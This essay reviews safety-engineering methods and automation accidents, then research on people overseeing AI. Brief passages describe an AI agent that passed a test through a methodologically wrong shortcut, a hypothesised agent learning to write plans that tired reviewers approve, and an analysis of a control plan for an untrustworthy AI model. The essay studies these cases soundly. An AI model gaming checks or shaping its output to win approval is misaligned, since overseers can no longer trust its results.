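STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson defends this by arguing that engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate from past failures, but design errors and human decisions don't occur at random in the same way, so a precise figure for them is misleading. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example of the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. Their maker estimated that a cell would vent hot gas once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, when the fleet had flown less than 100,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such events in that time would have been about one in 20,000.

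But a list of scenarios is not enough to decide whether an aircraft may fly tomorrow. In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that an uncorrected MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. According to the House committee, this assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. If only 95 did, the figure would be five times as high, about 75. The estimate was very uncertain but still useful, because even the lower figure was alarming. The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. A sensible compromise is to find the scenarios with STPA, attach probabilities where there are data, and show how far the answer depends on guesses about how people will respond.

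Another objection is that the results depend on the analyst, who has to draw the control structure and think of the causes. Leveson and Thomas partly answer this by noting that an analyst who mistakes a command for feedback will usually find the same scenarios in the later step that examines missing or delayed feedback. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal structure for scenarios, to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps. This should make analyses more consistent, but an analysis that looks complete can still rest on a false belief about the aircraft. Fault trees and FMEA have the same weakness. It would help to know how closely separate teams agree when they analyse the same design independently.

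### Resilience engineering

The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the night before the crash encountered the same fault and landed safely. They countered several nose-down movements, cut the power to the stabiliser motor, restored it, saw the problem return, and cut it again. They then flew to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. STPA is designed to prevent the situation they were in, and is less useful for understanding how they got out of it.

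Resilience engineering, which took shape as a field in the early 2000s, studies how people keep complex systems working. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel contrasts "Safety-I", which tries to make as few things as possible go wrong, with "Safety-II", which tries to make as many as possible go right. If a task fails once in 10,000 times, he argues, an organisation that studies only failures ignores the 9,999 times people made it work. David Woods, who studied mode errors with Sarter, studies whether a system can adapt when events go beyond what its designers planned for. Richard Cook, an anaesthetist, wrote in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always run with some parts broken, and that their workers keep them going by adapting from moment to moment.

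Much of the evidence comes from close observation of work, like the study of surgical staff who reconfigured a monitor before every operation. In 2005, Cook and Rasmussen described what happens when a hospital's intensive care beds are all full. A patient cannot leave the operating theatre until another patient leaves intensive care, and that patient may be waiting for a bed on a ward, so a small delay anywhere holds up everyone. Cook and Rasmussen called this "going solid", the operators' term for a boiler with no steam left in it. Managers can watch for it by counting empty beds.

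Few of the field's ideas are that easy to measure. An observer can call a system resilient if the crew recovers and brittle if it crashes, but unless someone measured resilience beforehand, the word adds little to what the outcome already shows. Studying only successes, like studying only disasters, leaves nothing to compare them with, so it is hard to tell a skilled improvisation from a lucky one.

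Leveson co-edited one of the field's first books in 2006 but later became one of the field's sharpest critics. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) writes that Hollnagel's "Safety-I" bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Her criticism is fair, since engineers were designing hazards out of systems long before anyone proposed Safety-II. Studying recoveries still has value, though, because designers cannot remove every hazard.

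The Lion Air recovery also shows why adapting is not enough. According to the NTSB, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed, altitude and control-pressure warnings. Indonesian investigators later found that the crew had not reported the shaking column or their use of the runaway stabiliser procedure. The next crew therefore did not know what had worked. In STAMP's terms, feedback was missing, and the recovery left the hazard in place for the next morning's flight.

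### Applications to AI

Researchers have begun to use these methods on machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people working in the industry about how they handled social and ethical risks, and asked for their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. The researchers concluded that both methods could give structure to work that was often inconsistent, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. These first reactions indicate whether people would consider the methods, but the study did not test how well the methods work in use.

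Later case studies applied the methods themselves. Edgar Jatho and colleagues used STPA on the databases that American states use to monitor prescriptions, some of which give each patient a computed risk score. A control-based method suits this case because even an accurate score could do harm if doctors took a high one as a reason to refuse treatment. Rismani and colleagues used both methods on systems that generate images from text, and found hazards in the links between models, users and development teams. In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published plan for keeping an untrustworthy AI model under control, and found causes that a less structured analysis could miss. The three studies show that analysts can apply STPA to AI, but not that the hazards they found were the important ones or that anyone prevented harm by acting on them.

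Kroll and colleagues argued more generally in 2026 that safe components do not make safe systems. Companies test an AI model for bias, toxic output or resistance to manipulation, and add filters to catch what gets through, but Kroll and colleagues regard all of these as properties of components. A good score may be necessary, but it can't establish that the model is safe in a particular hospital or office, any more than MCAS's performance on a tanker established that it was safe on an airliner. Treating a large model as a single component doesn't remove the problem, because the model still contains many interacting parts.

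One of their main examples is Chernobyl, where they find no specific component failure. This example is awkward because the reactor's control rods could briefly increase its power when operators inserted them to shut it down. Whether that is a bad component or a bad interaction depends on what the specification for a control rod includes. Similarly, if a company's specification for an AI model covers how nurses will use its answers, the company can test for some of what looked like a system problem. This weakens the slogan a little but supports the practical advice behind it, which is to examine the model together with the people and procedures around it.

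Kroll and colleagues also want organisations to appoint critics who look for ways a system could fail. They acknowledge that this can become a ritual, and cite experiments in which people assigned to play devil's advocate had limited effect. They think critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Boeing's engineers asked the right question about the sensor, but no rule required anyone to answer it before the aircraft flew.

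## Who takes the blame and who bears the harm, 2009–2025

Boeing relied on pilots to correct a fault that its engineers could have prevented through design. When such an arrangement fails, the person who was supposed to step in is the easiest to blame. Automation can also move harm onto people who never agreed to supervise a machine, such as pedestrians or benefit claimants.

### The moral crumple zone

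A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish, an anthropologist, chose the term "moral crumple zone" because an operator who takes the blame for a system largely beyond their control protects the technology's reputation in a similar way.

Elish mostly compares press coverage with official reports. Her main cases are the operators at Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. CNN's story on the investigators' final report on the crash led with the pilots' confusion and didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had already recognised a problem with ice in the speed sensors. She contrasts this with a 1986 newspaper article in which an expert promised that the new Airbus A320 would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

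Official rules have a similar effect. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, however much of the flight a computer controls. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

Elish offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample, because a New York Times headline blamed a "computer mistake". In her account, investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, and the therapists could not have seen the overdoses. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident. She did not count how often reporters blame operators. Her claim concerns public perceptions, particularly in the United States, not legal liability.

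### Air France 447

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French safety investigation agency BEA, describes what the pilots did wrong and why they were likely to make those mistakes. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls.

By 2:10:05 a.m., ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot and then the automatic throttle disconnected. The flight computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", in which they no longer prevent a stall.

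The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The copilot who was flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. The other copilot told him several times to descend, but he did not correct the climb enough.

The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. It stopped just after the captain returned, although the aircraft was in a deep stall and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The warning depended on angle-of-attack readings, which the computers rejected when the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, as he had to do to recover, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half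 minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

BEA lists six events that led to the crash, and five of them concern the crew's actions, but its explanations go well beyond the crew. Neither copilot had trained at high altitude for unreliable airspeed or for flying by hand. Their screens displayed no message that the measured speeds disagreed. The safety assessment had rated a loss of airspeed information as "major" (the same grade Boeing gave an MCAS failure) on the assumption that pilots would steady the aircraft and quickly identify the problem. BEA pointed out that a crew unable to steady the aircraft could not identify the problem either, so the two safeguards failed together.

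The companies and regulators also had warnings. Air France had begun replacing this type of probe the day before flight 447 took off. The European regulator had studied the icing and decided not to require replacement. French inspectors checked only about one Air France flight in 4,000 and made no specific comments about its crews, but an internal Air France review found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills.

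The French courts disagreed about what this meant for the companies' criminal liability. In 2023 a court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter. It found negligence but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025). Bir notes in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (2026) that the acquittal left civil liability in place.

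In May 2026 an appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter, calling them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the first court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted. The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, and the two fines together come to less than €2,000 per death. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal.

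This verdict is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, though it came almost 17 years after the crash. The word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the BEA's findings, since the aircraft was still flyable when the autopilot disconnected. The pilots' errors caused the crash, and the companies had made those errors more likely.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo with the company's experimental driving system, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The table follows the reconstruction in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

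| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Unknown object or vehicle, changing several times | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round it |
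| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; gradual slowing planned |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded its record of that object's earlier movement, so it never detected that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car travelled about 60 feet in that second and gave Vasquez no warning. After the delay, Uber's design allowed hard braking only if it could prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

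Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Engineers from the two companies fixed both problems after the crash.

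In the autumn of 2017 Uber reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber banned phones but rarely checked the videos of its operators. In the checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 people breaking the rule and dismissed nine. Managers should have realized from this that one bored person was an unreliable safeguard.

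Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, and her account was streaming a television programme throughout. Her lawyers disputed that she was watching it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

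Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

This fits Elish's prediction about who takes the blame, and she had posted the first version of her paper in April 2016, before the Tempe crash. But Vasquez could have watched the road. The outcome was unfair mainly because only she faced prosecution for a failure that Uber had made much more likely.

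It is harder to tell whether the test cars increased total risk. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, that most of these deaths were linked to human error, and that automation could reduce them significantly. About one person died per 90 million miles of human driving. Uber's test cars had driven roughly three million miles, so at that rate the chance of a death would have been about 3%. One crash cannot establish their true death rate, but it is not evidence that they were already safer than human drivers.

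Some risk may also have moved to other drivers. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automatic mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Elish noticed a similar pattern with Google's cars and suggested that they might drive in ways other people did not expect. The driver behind would usually take the blame. That risk moved to these drivers remains a plausible guess, because there are no comparable figures here for ordinary cars on the same roads.

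### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme moved risk to benefit recipients, who did not operate the system. Their benefits depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. From 2015, when the annual figure did not match what a person had reported, the government could divide the tax office's total by 26 and treat the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight unless they proved otherwise.

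Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. The annual total is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. The person then appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income from the benefits office. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, but people with irregular work are especially likely to need benefits.

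Staff had previously investigated mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for records. They sometimes used averaging, but mainly when they could find no better evidence. With most of this checking gone, the number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Recipients now had to find old payslips, sometimes from employers that no longer existed.

In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the Australian government's Robodebt scheme had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging would be unlawful. In July 2023 Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into the scheme, described it as "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". She had also heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued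 them for debts.

Robodebt increased harm as well as moving it. The software did the arithmetic its designers had specified, so testing the code for errors would not have exposed the problem. The records also provided poor feedback, because they did not distinguish people who paid a false debt to end the matter from people who really owed the money.

The public had no front-line operator to blame, and responsibility was spread across ministers and two departments. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times. In February 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission said it would investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, which taxpayers will fund.

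### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in 1999. Self-employed managers ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls. Managers could look for mistakes in paper accounts, but when a software fault in Horizon made money appear to be missing, they could not examine the underlying data. When Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, followed the helpline's instructions, a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled.

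The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, so it was both the alleged victim and the prosecutor. Courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. For years the Post Office also denied that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Some managers, including Hamilton, pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid prison for theft. Each conviction then seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable.

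Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge leading the public inquiry, published his first volume of findings in July 2025. He reported that about 1,000 people had been convicted with the help of Horizon data, and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction" that its data was always accurate.

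The branch managers fit the idea of a moral crumple zone better than Vasquez or the Air France pilots. They could see that something was wrong but had no way to find or correct the fault, and their convictions protected the system's reputation. By mid-2025, the government had paid over £1 billion in compensation, and police were still investigating people connected with the Post Office and Fujitsu.

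### Operators at fault and shared responsibility

Even in the Horizon cases, some operators were at fault. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 former branch managers but upheld those of three others, whose cases did not depend on Horizon data. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once. Ministers acknowledged that this would probably clear some guilty people, but reviewing each case would have kept innocent people waiting for years.

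Elish's concept helps investigators look beyond the nearest person, but it doesn't establish how much that person could have done. To judge that, investigators need to know what the operator could see, what actions were available, and how much time and training the operator had. By that standard, Vasquez deserves some blame, the Air France pilots deserve less, and a manager convicted over a false shortfall deserves none.

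Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a failure that nobody answers for it. Shared liability can also weaken the incentive to prevent failures. Suppose a safeguard costs 100 and would prevent an expected loss of 300, shared equally by five organisations. An organisation that installed it alone would spend 100 to save itself 60, so none has reason to do so. They could split the cost, but somebody would have to arrange it. A single organisation liable for the full 300 would have a clear reason to spend the 100.

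### Operator, manufacturer and deployer liability

A deployer is the organisation that puts a system to use, such as an airline or the Post Office. It may also be the manufacturer, as Uber was for its driving software.

| Who is liable | What liability encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Paying attention and following rules | The operator usually cannot change the design or afford to compensate victims |
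| Manufacturer | Safer designs and prompt warnings | The manufacturer may not control training or staffing, and victims may struggle to prove a defect |
| Deployer | Better training, staffing and checks on results | The deployer may not be able to inspect the technology, and can blame its users |

Recent laws have shifted some liability away from operators. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and a company takes responsibility instead. The person can lose this immunity by not responding to a request to take over. This is fairer than holding them responsible for every manoeuvre, but it makes the length and clarity of the request very important.

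The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and, in some technically complex cases, lets courts presume a defect that a victim would have great difficulty proving. That would help someone harmed by a faulty program on sale to the public, but not someone facing an unlawful debt from a government department. Requiring the department to prove each debt before collecting it would be more useful for a scheme like Robodebt.

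The best default is to put most of the liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For the faulty probes on flight 447 that was probably Airbus, for the pilots' training it was Air France, and for the Tempe crash it was mostly Uber. Operators should still answer for choices within their control, such as watching a TV programme at the wheel. Companies will often dispute where that control ends, as Amazon did when it attributed an incident involving one of its AI agents to "user error". Whoever holds the system's records should have to disclose them, because branch managers and crash victims cannot prove a fault in data they cannot see.

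## People overseeing learned systems, 2018–2026

An accounting program like Horizon follows rules that programmers wrote, so an expert with access to the code has a fair chance of finding a fault. A learned system has no such rules, because developers train it by adjusting numbers, sometimes billions of them, until its output fits a large set of examples. Nobody can fully predict what it will do with a new case. Lawmakers and companies have mostly responded by asking a person to watch the system and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have since tested how well people do this, mainly with doctors.

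### How learned systems fail

Engineers can specify when a car's brakes must engage, but developers can't write an equivalent rule for a program that looks for tumours. Instead, they train the program on thousands of scans that doctors have labelled. An inspector then has to judge the program by testing it, and the tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

A learned system's errors can also be hard to recognise. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes a false answer as fluently as a true one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy.

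A supplier can also change the model without changing its name. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. Users who had learned when to rely on the March version would have had to relearn this for the June one.

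Some failures are invisible to a person who sees one case at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor could overrule an alert but could not tell from it how many other patients the model had missed.

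### Human oversight in European law

Since May 2018, European data protection law has given people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. Lawmakers favored this because a person on the spot may notice something the tests did not anticipate, and because someone remains accountable for the result.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts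 on it. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

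Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. The demand for awareness looks especially weak, because in Skitka's experiments, training about automation bias did not help people notice events that an automated aid had missed. The two-person rule is more promising, but if both people start from the same plausible match, they may make the same mistake.

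### Combinations of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination scored at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results. Combinations did better than either partner alone when people were the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

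Some simple algebra helps to explain this. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and s the share of its correct answers that the overseer wrongly changes. The final accuracy is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c,

so the overseer improves on the AI only if

s < c(1 − a) / a.

The more accurate an AI is, the smaller the share of its correct answers an overseer can wrongly change before oversight lowers overall accuracy. Suppose the overseer corrects half of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the overseer can wrongly change up to 21% of its correct answers without doing so. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the limit is 2.6%.

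This arithmetic treats all errors as equally serious. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they catch the errors that would kill people. Vaccaro and colleagues also chose a demanding benchmark. For a hospital that doesn't intend to let the AI work alone, it is more useful to compare doctors with the AI to doctors without it.

That comparison depends on the task. In a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the model helped the physicians so little. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a more encouraging 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, although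 physicians with AI still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

Breast screening provides the best evidence of benefit. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their scans read by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. With AI support, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, some of which radiologists may have missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

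Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can easily check a spot the AI has marked, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would explain both sets of results, but he acknowledges that neither trial tested it.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Average results can hide how people perform when the AI is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experiment shows that even experts are susceptible, but not how often they would be misled at work, because wrong suggestions were far more common than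 in a clinic and no patient's health was at stake.

People can also be misled when an automated aid flags nothing, as Skitka's students were. In a small eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked alone, but only 39% when they worked with it. This does not contradict the Swedish trial, because AI support can increase the number of cancers found overall and still make a reader less likely to find the ones the AI misses.

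General training does not seem to prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested physicians who could consult a language model when they chose. According to Sánchez, the 44 physicians in the trial had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

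Planted errors may differ from the ones a model makes by itself. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered cases first without help and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Citations had a strong effect in both directions:

| | Without a supporting citation | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
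| Physician was right and resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

The citation adds 43 percentage points in the first case and subtracts 57 in the second, so physicians gain from citations only if the first case is at least 1.3 times as common as the second. The answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty, so the citation may not explain the whole difference.

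Warnings about particular answers may work better than general training. Researchers gave 72 physicians trained to use AI advice from ChatGPT that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. But the experimenters had planted the errors, and other models may catch planted errors more easily than ones they would have made themselves. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes and so fail to flag them.

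*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, in which a chatbot helped to prepare patients' visits to specialists. Statistical analysis could not reliably distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had this help from the notes of those who did not. This is some evidence that doctors do not routinely copy a chatbot's output, but it does not show how they would have handled a seriously wrong assessment. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it supposedly came from an AI or from a human expert.

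### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, provides a modern test of Bainbridge's concern that operators lose skills they no longer use. Software can draw a box around a suspected polyp while the doctor watches the screen. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

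Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for detecting polyps during colonoscopy. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the software. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

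The Polish study was observational, so AI may have caused only part of the drop, or none of it. Patients and working conditions may have changed between the two periods, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for several factors. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts. And the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention when the software was off.

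A Norwegian trial helps separate some of these possibilities. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages cannot be compared directly with the Polish ones.

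| | Before AI | While AI was in use | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4% (examinations without AI) | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% (with AI) | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% (with AI) | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. They point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, so any loss may be temporary. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software, since they found no more polyps with it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but some performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed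 a modest loss among them.

Even if the Polish estimate is right, AI could reduce the total number of missed adenomas. An earlier randomised trial found that software raised detection by 14.4 points, from 40.4% to 54.8%. If using it also lowers detection by 6 points in examinations done without it, detection improves overall once doctors use AI in more than 29% of examinations, since 6 ÷ (14.4 + 6) ≈ 0.29. The two figures come from different hospitals, and the Norwegian experts gained nothing from AI, so 29% is only a rough guide. The remaining risk would fall on patients whose doctor has the software switched off or whose clinic doesn't have it.

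### The case against oversight as now designed

Three works published in July and August 2026 argue that current forms of oversight are inadequate. Only one, Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), reports new observations, which come from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose staff test AI agents (systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools).

In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The staff discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". He also described a subtler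 problem that can occur when an agent moves data between two programming languages. If one language counts video frames from zero and the other from one, the agent can attach every label to the wrong frame and still produce a plausible graph.

Reviewing an agent's steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to find the two US presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart. Reading that record would take about half an hour. Users can write more detailed instructions beforehand, but the laboratory's staff worried that an agent given very detailed ones would only assemble a solution they had already supplied.

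Passi and Singh conclude that an overseer must know the system, see what it is doing and have control over it before the power to intervene is useful. Their cases support this well for checks on finished work, but their broader claims go beyond what one laboratory can support. The staff did not watch the agents continuously, so the fieldwork provides little direct evidence about live monitoring. Passi and Singh also warn that users may become moral crumple zones, but the fieldwork recorded no one taking the blame for an agent's mistake.

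They recommend letting users click on a result to see the steps behind it, and giving overseers enough time and authority to act, but they have not tested these proposals. A clickable result would have exposed the shortcut with the flies only if someone had doubted an answer that looked right. For that problem, the staff could use data in which no single fly resembles the average.

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Passi also co-wrote this paper, so the two works are not fully independent. The paper reports no new experiments. Its evidence includes research on lost skills, complaints from programmers tired of approving agents' requests, and early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Most of these people were using AI to do a task rather than supervising it, and the colonoscopy studies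 conflict on whether even such use erodes skill.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, the agent will learn to present plans that are easy to approve. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it happening in a deployed agent. A company could look for it by having fresh reviewers recheck a random sample of approved plans and seeing whether errors become more common over time.

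Proposed remedies include having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, rotating staff, and requiring regular work without AI. Recording a judgement first should make people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion. In Everett's trial, however, AI improved diagnosis whichever opinion came first, so the order may matter more for resisting the AI's errors than for average accuracy. Regular work without AI is a sensible precaution, but no study has established how much of it people need.

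Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. Airport security already does something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of bags. But a small test gives an employer only a rough estimate of an overseer's skill. An overseer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere between about 56% and 94%. If one answer in 50 contains a planted error and one in 1,000 a real one, the overseer sees 20 planted errors for every real one and may get good at spotting only the planted kind. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring staff this way is a form of surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their scores instead of their oversight.

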